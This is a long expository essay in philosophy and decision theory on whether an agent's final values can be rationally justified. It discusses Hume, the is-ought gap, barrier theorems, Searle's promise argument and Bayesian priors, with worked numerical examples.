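# Whether an agent's values can be justified or are arbitrary starting points

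## Beliefs, values and what it would mean to justify a value

In philosophy and decision theory, an agent is anything that can choose what to do based on what it believes and wants. Philosophers and statisticians have worked out in some detail how an agent should revise its beliefs when it learns something. Whether anything could guide the revision of its values in the same way is an old question that remains open. Some hold that an agent's most basic values are starting points, which it can use reasoning to pursue but not to criticise. They usually trace this view to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Others hold that an agent can be wrong about what to want, just as it can be wrong about facts. Both camps use the same few terms, and a fair part of their disagreement depends on what "justify" means.

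### Credences and utilities

Belief comes in degrees. Someone may be certain of being alive today, fairly confident of being alive next month, and unsure whether a talk next month will go well. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents two norms for an agent's credences as the core of the Bayesian approach. First, at any one time, the agent's credences must obey the laws of probability, so that its credences in all the rival possibilities add up to 1. Second, when the agent learns some evidence E, it must conditionalise, which means dropping to zero its credence in every possibility that E rules out, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until the total is 1 again. The new credence in a hypothesis H then equals the old credence in H given E.

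An agent's prior is the set of credences it holds before it takes some body of evidence into account. Conditionalisation needs a prior but does not supply one, so two agents can apply it correctly to the same evidence and still disagree if their priors differ.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number representing how much an agent values it. The standard way to find these numbers uses gambles, an approach Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and the odds are varied until the traveller has no preference. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters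 of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be assigned 0, 0.75 and 1, or 1, 4 and 5, because only the relative distances matter and the zero and unit can be chosen freely. The numbers represent what this traveller prefers and how strongly, but they don't establish whether anyone ought to prefer Cardiff.

Under expected utility theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the act will lead to it. This is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), although it has rivals that handle risk-aversion or incomparable goods differently. By design, it constrains only how an agent's attitudes fit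 together and leaves open which desires are appropriate.

A final value is something an agent cares about for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it cares about only as a means. An agent can care about the same thing in both ways. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because worry keeps him awake. Many philosophers call wanting something for its own sake an "intrinsic desire". The word "intrinsic" can mislead, because it can also refer to value that depends only on a thing's internal properties. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, separate that kind of value from final value. For example, someone might treasure an old letter for its own sake because of who wrote it, which is not an internal property of the letter.

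### A glass of water

A thirsty agent has a glass of well water in front of it. Drinking clean water is worth 10 to this agent, drinking contaminated water −50, and leaving the glass alone 0. Its credence that the water is contaminated is 5%. The expected utility of drinking is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 9.5 − 2.5 = 7,

which beats 0, so the agent wants to drink. Then it tests the water, and the test comes up positive. Suppose the test flags 76% of contaminated samples and 6% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 such glasses, 50 would be contaminated and the test would flag 38 of them; 950 would be clean and it would flag 57. Of the 95 flagged glasses, then, 38 are contaminated. An agent that conditionalises moves to a credence of 40%, and the expected utility of drinking becomes

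0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × (−50) = 6 − 20 = −14.

The agent now prefers not to drink, as it would at any credence above one in six, although its utilities are still 10, −50 and 0. It also had reason to want the test. Without a test, the best it can do is drink, with an expected utility of 7. If it can test for free and drink only when the result is negative, its expected utility is about 8.3. The statistician I. J. Good proved more generally in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision. Evidence can therefore reverse an agent's desires, and beliefs about evidence can create new ones, without any change in its utility function.

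Evidence plainly governs instrumental values, then, and nobody in the debate denies it. But the example is less tidy than it looks, because −50 is hardly a final value. What the agent minds is presumably the illness. If a chemist showed that the contaminant was harmless, −50 would rise too. Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory makes this explicit. Jeffrey assigns a desirability to every proposition, and computes it from the different ways in which the proposition could be true:

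Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p).

The desirability of "I drink this" is the average of the desirabilities of drinking it when it is clean and when it is contaminated, weighted by how likely each is if I drink. Each of those cases can be split again, for example into drinking it contaminated and falling ill, and drinking it contaminated and staying well. The formula does not specify the level at which final values begin. The dispute is about these final values, which are whatever the agent would still care about after describing the outcomes in so much detail that no further fact about consequences could change how much it cared.

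Some desires are neither final nor quite instrumental, because their object is an instance of something the agent already values rather than a means to it. For example, someone who holds civility as a final value may want to say nothing to a drunk shouting in the street, because staying silent is itself civil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls these realizer desires and describes their origin as relatively uncontroversial: like instrumental desires, they come from reasoning about how to get or realise something the agent already wants. There is much less agreement about the origin of final values.

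### What moves an agent and what gives it reason

Philosophers often explain the difference between beliefs and desires by their direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, whereas a desire calls for the world to change to match it. If the agent believes the water is clean and it is not, the belief is at fault. If the agent wants clean water and the glass is dirty, it keeps the desire and looks for another glass. (Some theorists of predictive processing, on which the brain works by predicting its input, treat the desire itself as a kind of prediction.)

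On one reading of the direction-of-fit metaphor, beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. On another, causal reading, the world tends to produce true beliefs and desires tend to produce a world that satisfies them. Neither reading shows that a desire can never be mistaken. A desire might be mistaken because its object is not worth having, even though it is not mistaken merely for being unsatisfied. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed a view of this sort, on which desiring something for its own sake is correct when that thing really is desirable. Direction of fit does not settle whether there are facts about what is desirable.

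The Humean theory of motivation builds on the same contrast. It holds that action requires both a belief and a distinct desire. Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, summarizes it by saying that our actions serve "our values according to our credences". Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, splits the theory into two claims. The first is that action requires a desire, and no other mental state except a belief about means. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if its premises already include a desire. The glass of water example fits both claims, since the agent was averse to falling ill from the start.

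The claim about reasoning is the one that bears on final values, and opponents can reject it while accepting most of the rest. On the rationalist position, as PhilPapers summarises it, the belief that one is morally obliged to give $200 to Oxfam can directly produce a desire to give, without any earlier desire to do whatever morality requires. Other anti-Humeans posit "besires", single states that both represent the world and motivate. Sinhababu replies that desires have characteristic features. They bring pleasure when their objects become more likely, they draw attention, and vivid images strengthen them; aversions bring anxiety and then relief. If people acted without such experiences, that would be a reason to reject the Humean theory, so the theory is a testable claim about human beings. Sinhababu says it may not hold for every possible agent.

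All of this concerns motivation, which is separate from justification. A motivating reason is a consideration for which someone acts, and a normative reason is one that counts in favour of acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may be both a good reason for it and the minister's own reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, which motivates her but does not justify the tax. A normative reason can also exist without motivating the person it applies to. In Derek Parfit's example, someone is about to jump into a canal without noticing that it is frozen. The ice is an excellent reason not to jump, but it does not motivate them because they are unaware of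 it.

So one can accept that only desires move people and still think that those desires can be rationally criticized. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, holds that Hume was right about motivation but that some reasons bind agents whatever they want. The Humean theory implies that final values are beyond criticism only if we add a premise that ties reasons to existing motivations. The best-known such premise is Bernard Williams's claim that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead there from motivations the person already has. Accounts of normative reasons divide roughly over whether reasons depend on motivations in this way. On a simple desire-based account, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go because Ronnie wants to dance. On a value-based account, the end must be worth pursuing for some reason other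 than that the agent wants it.

### Four ways a value might be grounded

People who ask whether a value is "rationally grounded" may have at least four different tests in mind.

Under one test, a value is justified if purely factual premises logically entail that the agent ought to hold it. The is-ought gap is the claim that no such premises exist. But most reasonable beliefs about the future would fail an equivalent test. For example, seeing a hundred black ravens does not entail that the next one will be black. So failing this test is not enough to make a value arbitrary.

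The claim that reason as such requires a value is much stronger than the claim that consistency does. The usual argument for consistency is the money pump. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, they should be willing to swap it for B, swap B for C, and then give up C plus a dollar to get A back. They are now a dollar poorer, and the cycle can begin again. The argument shows that at least one of these preferences must change, but not which. Someone who ranks the options A, B, C is safe from the pump, and so is someone who ranks them C, B, A. Consistency rules out only certain combinations of preferences, whereas a demand of reason as such would have to pick out particular final values for every agent, wherever it started. Smith acknowledges that people can want very different things for their own sakes, even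 when each person's wants are as general, coherent and unified as anyone could ask.

*Evidence might change a value.* Instrumental values pass this test easily. A final value passes only if learning a fact could make it rational to care more or less about something for its own sake. A change caused by experience is not enough, since a blow to the head could end someone's love of opera without giving them any reason against opera. If Sinhababu's claim about reasoning is right, reasoning from beliefs alone could not rationally change a final value, at least in human beings.

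*The agent might endorse a value on reflection.* People have desires about their own desires, which Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires and took to be the mark of a person. Someone can want to yell at the drunk outside and also want not to act on that desire. Often, though, the second desire is instrumental, as when the person fears that the drunk might throw rocks at the window. Reflection has then only applied one of the agent's values to another. Smith raises a harder problem with two invented philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Both are excellent, and each adjusts principles and particular judgements until they fit together, a procedure called reflective equilibrium. Each weighs the other's premises and finds grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. Both can now endorse their values wholeheartedly, but the procedure doesn't settle whose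 premises deserved to be accepted in the first place.

A value may pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose Ben wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win for its own sake. No set of facts entails that he should want this, and reason hardly demands it of everyone. But the desire is consistent with the rest of what he wants, and he may be glad to have it. A smoker's craving can also be consistent enough with the smoker's other preferences, but the smoker may wish to be rid of it. And if reason itself requires concern for other people, then a contented egoist who has thought it all through passes the test of reflection but fails the test of what reason requires.

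The word "arbitrary" also needs care. Smith once proposed that final desires escape arbitrariness only if every possible agent whose desires were immune to rational criticism would share them. Agreement among actual people would not be enough, because it would be contingent. Even if everyone alive wanted nothing except as much pleasure in the world as possible, everyone in another possible world might want something else. Smith now thinks the argument for such convergence failed, because it needed a way to tell credible premises from bad ones without already assuming what was desirable. The standard is also very strict. A value that all human beings shared and endorsed, and that no evidence counted against, would still be arbitrary by this standard, though many people would not call it arbitrary.

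## The argument that facts alone cannot establish values

People usually credit Hume with the idea that facts cannot establish values. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he made two separate claims that bear on it. The first is that no preference is contrary to reason, and the second is that nobody has explained how to deduce what ought to be from what is. A person can accept either claim without the other. A follower of Kant may agree that no "ought" follows from an "is" and still hold that some preferences are irrational. Someone who thinks "wrong" simply means "what most people disapprove of" could deduce moral conclusions from an opinion poll and still agree with Hume that it is not irrational to prefer what is wrong.

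### The scratched finger

Hume makes the claim about preferences in a section on what moves the will. He argues there that reason compares ideas, as in mathematics, and discovers causes and effects, but that neither activity can start an action by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts to help him pay a debt or trade at market. If he cared about neither, the arithmetic would not move him to act. Reasoning shows him what effects his actions will have, but the prospect of pleasure or pain motivates him. Hume therefore calls reason "the slave of the passions", using "passions" to include desires as well as emotions.

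Hume then argues that a passion cannot conflict with reason. A state of mind can be contrary to reason only if it is false, meaning that it misrepresents something, and he thinks passions represent nothing. Being angry no more refers to another object than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. So a passion is unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief about what exists or leads someone to choose means that will not work. Without such a mistake, Hume finds nothing contrary to reason even in preferring "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his own finger. He says the same of choosing one's own total ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, and of preferring what one admits is one's own lesser good. Reason as he understands it therefore requires neither prudence nor morality.

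Hume says that the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" the preference about the finger. He is not calling the preference acceptable, and he can still condemn it on other grounds, because he thinks actions can deserve praise or blame without being reasonable or unreasonable. He also does not expect people to have it, since most of us have calm passions, such as benevolence and the love of life, which disturb us so little that we mistake them for reason. He accepts that evidence changes desires. Someone who longs for a fruit because it looks delicious will stop longing for it when they learn that it tastes foul, much as the thirsty agent stopped wanting the well water.

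The weak point in Hume's argument is the premise that passions represent nothing. A desire for a fruit is about that fruit, unlike being five feet tall, which isn't about anything. Hume's defenders can appeal instead to direction of fit, arguing that a desire has an object but doesn't describe it, and so cannot misdescribe it. That is a better premise, but someone who shares Judith Jarvis Thomson's view could accept it and still call some desires mistaken. Hume's conclusion follows if "contrary to reason" means "false, or based on a falsehood". Philosophers who think reason demands more tend to treat the scratched finger as a counterexample to his account of reason.

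### From "is" to "ought"

The other claim appears later in the *Treatise*, where Hume adds it to a longer argument that moral distinctions do not come from reason. He holds that reason can only compare ideas or infer matters of fact, and argues that it cannot discover wrongness in either way. If comparing ideas could reveal wrongness, the same relations would be wrong wherever they occurred. But a sapling that outgrows and kills the oak it sprang from stands in the same relation to its parent as a child who commits parricide, and nobody blames the sapling. Hume considers the reply that only the child has a will, and answers that the will is just a different cause of the same relation, though many readers would say that the will is what makes the difference. If wrongness were a matter of fact that reason could infer, we should be able to find it by examining a wrong act. In a wilful murder,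 Hume finds passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice, until he looks inward and finds a feeling of disapproval.

Hume observes that in every system of morality he has met, the author begins with statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then moves without notice to statements joined by "ought" and "ought not". Since "ought" expresses a new relation, Hume wants the author to explain it and to justify what "seems altogether inconceivable", which is how it can be deduced from entirely different relations.

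Read strictly, this passage is a challenge to other writers, and it concerns only deduction. Hume does not prove that nobody could meet the challenge, nor does he deny that some actions are vicious. Just before this passage, he writes that calling an action vicious means only that one's nature produces a feeling of blame on contemplating it. Taken literally, that would let a fact about someone's feelings entail a moral verdict, so Hume himself would have derived a value from a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports heated debate about what he meant by each of his main theses in ethics, and remarks like this help explain it.

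Hume connects his two claims through what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls the Influence Argument. It holds that moral distinctions can influence what people do but reason alone cannot, so moral distinctions do not come from reason alone. The premise about reason comes from Hume's discussion of the passions, so the argument is only as strong as that discussion. The logical gap between facts and values does not depend on any theory of motivation, and logicians have tested it separately.

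### Tea-drinking and the barrier theorems

Some philosophers find it obvious that facts alone cannot establish values. Others, as Magnus and Mandle note, think that counterexamples by Arthur Prior (1960) and John Searle (1964) show this claim to be false, and still others think that a refined version can be proved. Prior had defended a form of the claim in 1949.

Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book by the logician Gillian Russell, presents Prior's counterexample as a dilemma. Tea-drinking is common in England, and this fact entails that either the habit is common there or every New Zealander ought to be shot, because a statement entails any "either/or" statement that has it as one of the options. If this "either/or" statement is moral, a fact has entailed a moral conclusion. If it is not, it can be combined with another non-moral premise, that tea-drinking is not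 common in England. Together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, so non-moral premises have again entailed a moral conclusion.

Nobody could use this method to find out what to do. The only factual reason given for accepting the "either/or" statement is that tea-drinking is common, and anyone who relies on that reason cannot also assume that tea-drinking is uncommon. But the example does refute the simplest version of the claim that facts alone cannot establish values, and defenders of that claim have had to restate it.

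Under Pigden's 1989 repair, new moral vocabulary can appear in the conclusion of a valid argument only if replacing it would leave the argument valid. In the tea-drinking argument, for example, we can replace "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" and the inference is still valid. Pigden must therefore deny that the logic of "ought" is really logic, because the rule exempts logical words such as "not" and "or". Gerhard Schurz's 1997 version allows logics of "ought". He proved that whatever falls within the scope of a newly introduced "ought" can be replaced in the same way, so "ought to be shot" could become "ought to be pampered". But Schurz has to begin with an agreed list of normative expressions, and the two sides are often arguing about whether an expression belongs on that list.

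Restall and Russell (2010) point out in *Barriers to Consequence* that Prior's trick also works against principles that hardly anyone doubts, such as the principle that premises about the past never entail a conclusion about the future. For example, "Moore was an Apostle" (a member of a Cambridge society) entails "Either Moore was an Apostle or there will be a climate catastrophe". The sensible response is to state the principle about past and future more carefully, and the same repair should then work for the principle that facts never entail an "ought".

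Russell, in *How to Prove Hume’s Law*, gives an improved version. A model contains a set of possible worlds, one of which is actual, and some of which are "superb". "It ought to be that p" is true when p holds in every superb world. A sentence is normative if it can go from true to false when we change only which worlds count as superb. "Tea-drinking is common in England" does not change in this way, so it is descriptive. The theorem is then:

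Descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion stays true whichever worlds we choose as superb.

To prove this, suppose the exception does not apply. Then in some model the premises are true, and some new choice of superb worlds makes the conclusion false. The premises stay true under the new choice because they are descriptive. The premises can therefore be true while the conclusion is false, so they do not entail it.

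This answers both halves of Prior's dilemma. When tea-drinking is common, the "either/or" statement is true whatever ought to be the case, so the first inference falls under the exception. In the second inference, the premises taken together are not all descriptive, because once tea-drinking is uncommon, the truth of the "either/or" statement depends on what ought to happen to New Zealanders. The exception also covers an example that George Mavrodes raised in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", then "she cannot do it" entails "it is not the case that she ought to do it". In *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, Vranas (2010) had objected to the earlier theorem on the grounds that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". The exception covers this entailment too.

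The exception covers every valid argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion, because descriptive premises stay true however we choose the superb worlds, and so must anything they entail. The theorem therefore rules out none of these arguments. It shows instead that facts can yield only normative conclusions that hold under every standard compatible with those facts. For example, an agent can infer from the facts that it has no duty to do the impossible, but not whether to spare its finger or the world when both are possible, because standards that favour either one fit the same facts.

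Pigden concludes that a proof that "is" does not entail "ought" gives no support to the view that value claims are neither true nor false. The past does not entail the future either, but nobody infers from this that there are no facts about the future. The gap between "is" and "ought" is also compatible with the idea that moral facts depend on other facts, so that two situations could not differ morally without differing in some other way. This dependence might hold in every possible world without being a truth of logic.

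### Searle's promise

Russell's model lets standards vary freely while the facts stay the same. Someone who thinks that an ordinary factual word already carries an obligation in its meaning would object to that. Searle, an American philosopher of language, thought that "promise" was such a word. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) he went from a fact about speech to an obligation in five steps:

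1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

The step from Jones's words to a promise requires some further facts, for example that Jones speaks English and is not acting in a play. Searle then treats it as true by definition that to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. The last two steps hold "other things being equal", since Smith might release Jones from the promise or Jones might have a more urgent duty. For Searle, it is an institutional fact that Jones promised, just as it is an institutional fact that two people are married. Such facts are still facts, even though they exist only within a system of rules.

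The usual reply, which R. M. Hare made in the same year, is that the derivation assumes the duty to keep promises. Saying certain words creates an obligation only given the rule that people who say them must do as they said. An anthropologist could report that rule without accepting it, and could then conclude only that Jones has an obligation according to the local practice, which is another fact about the practice. To conclude that Jones really ought to pay, one has to endorse the rule, which Hare held to be a moral principle.

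Heal observes in *Mind and Value* that a person can acknowledge some "oughts" and still disregard them. A mourner may agree that by the standards of funerals she ought to wear something sombre, but wear yellow anyway because she finds the custom silly. Searle's defenders can answer that Jones is in a different position from the mourner, because he invoked the rule himself to win Smith's trust. That seems a fair complaint against Jones, but it does not make him care. A swindler who says the words in the right circumstances has promised in every sense that Searle's steps require, and he may still place no value on paying. Even if the derivation succeeds, it gives him an obligation without changing his final values.

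### Norms behind factual beliefs

In the essay *Is Requires Ought* (2019), Jessica Taylor argues that an agent able to justify its factual beliefs must already accept some "ought" claims. For example, a mathematician who believes she has checked a proof is justified only if she was trying to do certain things, such as reading the notation correctly. Similarly, if someone sees a plate on a table and asks why he should trust the impression, his answer will treat his visual system as being there to give him accurate information. If he learned that it was failing at this, he ought to reconsider whether there is a plate.

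The argument covers only beliefs that an agent can defend, at least by asking why they are likely to be correct. Cats get around well without doing this, and a computer program can print theorems of arithmetic without any view about what it ought to print. Taylor replies that the program cannot ask where its axioms came from, and that a mathematician who relies on it follows many norms to make sure its output is trustworthy. This reply saves the thesis, but the norms may simply be part of what Taylor means by a reflective agent.

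The "ought" here is thin, because for Taylor an agent believes that it should do X when it is set on making it true that it does X. The claim therefore amounts to saying that justified belief requires certain aims. Heal asks whether norms of this sort bind everyone or derive from goals that a person might not have. Keeping sharp edges away from one's skin is good advice because people do not want to be cut. If the advice to check proofs carefully works in the same way, it expresses an instrumental value for anyone who needs accurate beliefs for any purpose.

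So the argument does little to narrow the range of final values. Taylor accepts that these norms constrain action without settling it. Someone who would let the world be destroyed to save a finger needs accurate perception and sound reasoning as much as anyone, and two agents could follow the same rules of evidence exactly while wanting opposite things for their own sake. The argument does give a further reason not to call values arbitrary just because no facts entail them. *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist* (2025) offers an example of an epistemic norm, which is that someone who is wondering whether P and gets overwhelming evidence for it should believe P. No set of facts entails that norm either. If this made the norm arbitrary, factual beliefs would rest on arbitrary norms too.

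### The gap in terms of credences

A Bayesian agent does not need facts to entail values. If claims about value can be true or false, the agent can have credences in them, and a fact can make such a claim more likely without proving it.

Take an agent that is unsure whether fish feel pain (F) and whether fishing is wrong (W). Its credence that fishing is wrong must satisfy

P(W) = P(W | F) × P(F) + P(W | not F) × P(not F).

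Suppose an agent thinks fishing is 90% likely to be wrong if fish feel pain and 20% likely if they do not. If its credence that they feel pain is 0.5, its credence that fishing is wrong is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. Then it reads some physiology, and its credence that fish feel pain rises to 0.9. As long as the physiology bears on the morality of fishing only through the question of pain, the two conditional credences stay the same, and its credence that fishing is wrong rises to 0.81 + 0.02 = 0.83. A second agent reads the same physiology but thinks fishing is 20% likely to be wrong whether or not fish feel pain, so its credence that fishing is wrong stays at 0.2.

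The change in P(W) is the change in P(F) multiplied by the difference between the two conditional credences. This is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for the first agent and 0.4 × 0 = 0 for the second. The laws of probability fix a conditional credence only where logic does, for example at 1 when F entails W. Since F entails neither W nor its negation, both agents are coherent. A third agent that thinks fishing is *less* likely to be wrong if fish feel pain is also coherent.

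Prior's example is harmless in this setting. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that tea-drinking is common and 0.01 that New Zealanders ought to be shot, and treats the two as independent. Learning that tea-drinking is common raises its credence in the "either/or" statement from 0.505 to 1, but its credence that New Zealanders ought to be shot stays at 0.01.

The formula can also seem to allow inferences in the wrong direction, from values to facts. Basl and Coons (2017), in *Ought to Is*, consider someone who reasons that eating fish is permissible, that it would not be permissible if it caused fish severe and avoidable pain, and therefore that it causes them no such pain. The argument is valid, but it is a poor way to learn whether fish feel pain. In the numbers above, if the first agent started with a credence of 0.5 that fish feel pain and then became certain that fishing is not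 wrong, that credence would drop to about 0.11. But the agent's confidence that fishing is permissible would normally come partly from doubting that fish feel pain, so using it to support that doubt would count the same evidence twice. Basl and Coons argue that whenever a moral premise depends on contingent facts like this, the inference is either circular or relies on a false assumption.

They contrast such premises with moral claims that someone holds "come what may", however the facts turn out. "Fishing is wrong" depends on what fish are like, at least for the first agent. "Causing severe and avoidable pain is wrong" does not, and a claim of this kind is what lies behind its conditional credence of 0.9. The physiology changed the agent's view of fishing and left its view of pain alone, in the same way that the water test changed what the thirsty agent wanted to drink without changing its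 aversion to illness. (On the Humean theory, the agent must also want to avoid doing wrong before any of this affects what it does.)

Evidence might still bear on the claim about pain itself. If a friend with good judgement told the second agent that animal suffering matters, the agent might change its mind, but only if it already thought that the friend's saying so made the claim more likely to be true. The same goes for pleasure and reward, if an agent treats them as evidence about what is valuable. These judgements about what counts as evidence may rest on earlier evidence, but the chain ends in a prior that the agent held before it had any. This doesn't settle whether the prior can be justified, since the agent's factual beliefs rest on priors too. If the agent began with a credence of zero that animal suffering matters, no testimony or physiological evidence to which it had given a nonzero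 probability could raise that credence.

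## Whether values are in the same position as prior beliefs

If values are arbitrary because they are unsupported starting points, an agent's prior beliefs seem arbitrary too, along with every belief built on them. Someone who trusts science but dismisses values as arbitrary therefore has to find a relevant difference between values and prior beliefs.

### Choosing a prior

The laws of probability rule out very few priors. In *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, imagines an agent born with a credence of 0.9 that its lottery ticket will win, when the true odds are one in a hundred million. This agent can be coherent, and it would consider it a mistake to lower its credence, just as we would consider it a mistake to raise ours. Philosophers call the question of which priors are reasonable, and why, the problem of the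 priors.

One answer is the principle of indifference, under which an ignorant agent gives equal credence to every possibility. But there are many ways to divide up the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and the agent knows nothing else about them. If the agent gives equal credence to equal ranges of length, its credence that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less is 1/2. The area of a face can be up to 4 cm² and the volume up to 8 cm³, so the same credence is 1/4 if the agent uses equal ranges of area and 1/8 if it uses equal ranges of volume. The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that each state of partial information had exactly one correct prior, but he needed principles beyond indifference to find it.

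Another answer favours simple hypotheses. In a version due to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the agent imagines a general-purpose computer running a random program, and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A history of the world whose program is ten bits shorter than a rival's therefore counts for 1,024 times as much. But the length of a program depends on the computer. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, points out in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* that a prior of this kind contains information about which computer it uses, although it is supposed to represent total ignorance, and he asks where that information came from. The choice of computer matters less than it might, because any such computer can run another's programs with a translator. If c bits are enough for a translator in either direction, the two priors never differ by more than a factor of about 2ᶜ, although there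 is no limit on how large c can be.

### How evidence brings priors together

Many Bayesians reply that the choice of prior hardly matters in the long run. Take two agents watching a coin that may be biased. Each represents its uncertainty about the coin's chance of heads by a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. The mean, a/(a + b), is the agent's credence that the next toss will land heads. After h heads and t tails, conditionalisation turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + h, b + t), so the parameters work like a stock of tosses the agent has already seen. One agent starts with Beta(1, 1), which has a mean of 0.50, and the other with Beta(20, 1), which has a mean of 0.95. After ten tosses with seven heads they are still far apart, at 0.667 and 0.871. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, their credences are

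(1 + 700) / (2 + 1,000) = 0.700 and (20 + 700) / (21 + 1,000) = 0.705.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Suppose that two agents with priors P and Q watch the same endless series of observations, x₁, x₂ and so on, and that neither rules out what the other allows, meaning that neither gives a credence of zero to anything to which the other gives more than zero. Then both are certain in advance that

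the largest value of |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)| shrinks to 0 as n grows,

where A can be any claim about the rest of the series. Their opinions merge, however far apart they began.

The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes. An agent that started with Beta(20,000, 1) would still have a credence of 0.986 in heads after the same 1,000 tosses. The theorem's condition is also easy to break, because it covers claims about the whole endless series as well as about single tosses. After h heads and t tails, an agent that started with Beta(1, 1) has a credence of (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) in heads on the next toss, a rule that goes back to Laplace. Another agent, just as coherent, might use the reverse rule, (t + 1)/(h + t + 2), so that the more heads it sees, the less it expects another. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses its credence in heads is 0.300, and if the coin goes on landing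 heads 70% of the time, the gap between the two agents never closes. The theorem does not apply to them, because the agent with the reverse rule is certain from the start that the proportion of heads will approach exactly one half, and the other gives that a credence of zero. So evidence brings agents into agreement only if they already agree about a good deal, including roughly how to learn from experience.

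### Why values lack this remedy

To see whether values could merge in the same way, let V be the claim that suffering is bad for its own sake. An agent that conditionalises on an observation E revises its odds on V as follows:

P(V | E) / P(not V | E) = [P(V) / P(not V)] × [P(E | V) / P(E | not V)].

The last factor compares how likely the observation E is if V is true with how likely it is if V is false. If E is equally likely either way, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many such observations the agent makes.

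In the coin case, the hypothesis itself determines this factor. The hypothesis that a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads specifies how likely heads is, so two agents who disagree about the coin still agree on how strongly each toss supports each hypothesis. The claim that suffering is bad does not specify how likely any observation is. An agent has to add an assumption, such as that people are more likely to feel horror at suffering if it really is bad. If two agents start with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in a value claim V, and both think a certain kind of experience is twice as likely if V is true, ten independent experiences of this kind take their credences to 0.9999 and 0.991. They end up close to agreement, as the agents watching the coin do. But if both start at 0.5, and one thinks the experience is twice as likely when V is true while the other thinks it is twice as likely when V is false,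 the same ten experiences take them to 0.999 and 0.001.

All of this assumes that a value is a belief, so an agent can have a credence in it. If a final value is only a feature of the agent's utility function, there is no V to put into the formula, and no observation can be more likely under one value than another.

Observation cannot correct some factual beliefs either. Bertrand Russell imagined that the world might have sprung into being five minutes ago, complete with fossils and apparent memories. We would expect to observe exactly the same things in that world as in one billions of years old, so no observation favours either hypothesis. Yet hardly anyone thinks this makes belief in the past arbitrary. Our prior favours an old world, probably because it gives simpler explanations more weight. It is hard to see what could similarly favour some values over others. A utility function that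 counted only hydrogen atoms would be simpler than any human being's, but its simplicity is no reason to adopt it.

### Every justification starts somewhere

The problem of the priors is one case of the regress problem, which has been familiar since the ancient sceptics. If someone gives a reason for a claim, we can ask for a reason for that reason, and so on. The chain either never ends, returns to a claim it has already used, or stops at a claim with no further support. This applies to both beliefs and values.

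In *Created Already In Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky uses a story by Lewis Carroll to explain why argument alone cannot supply a starting point. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion, Z, from two premises, A and B. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that they lead to Z, so Achilles adds a third premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z, and Achilles can keep adding premises forever without changing this. The Tortoise lacks the habit of moving from premises to a conclusion. A rock lacks it too, and writing premises on the rock would not give it that habit.

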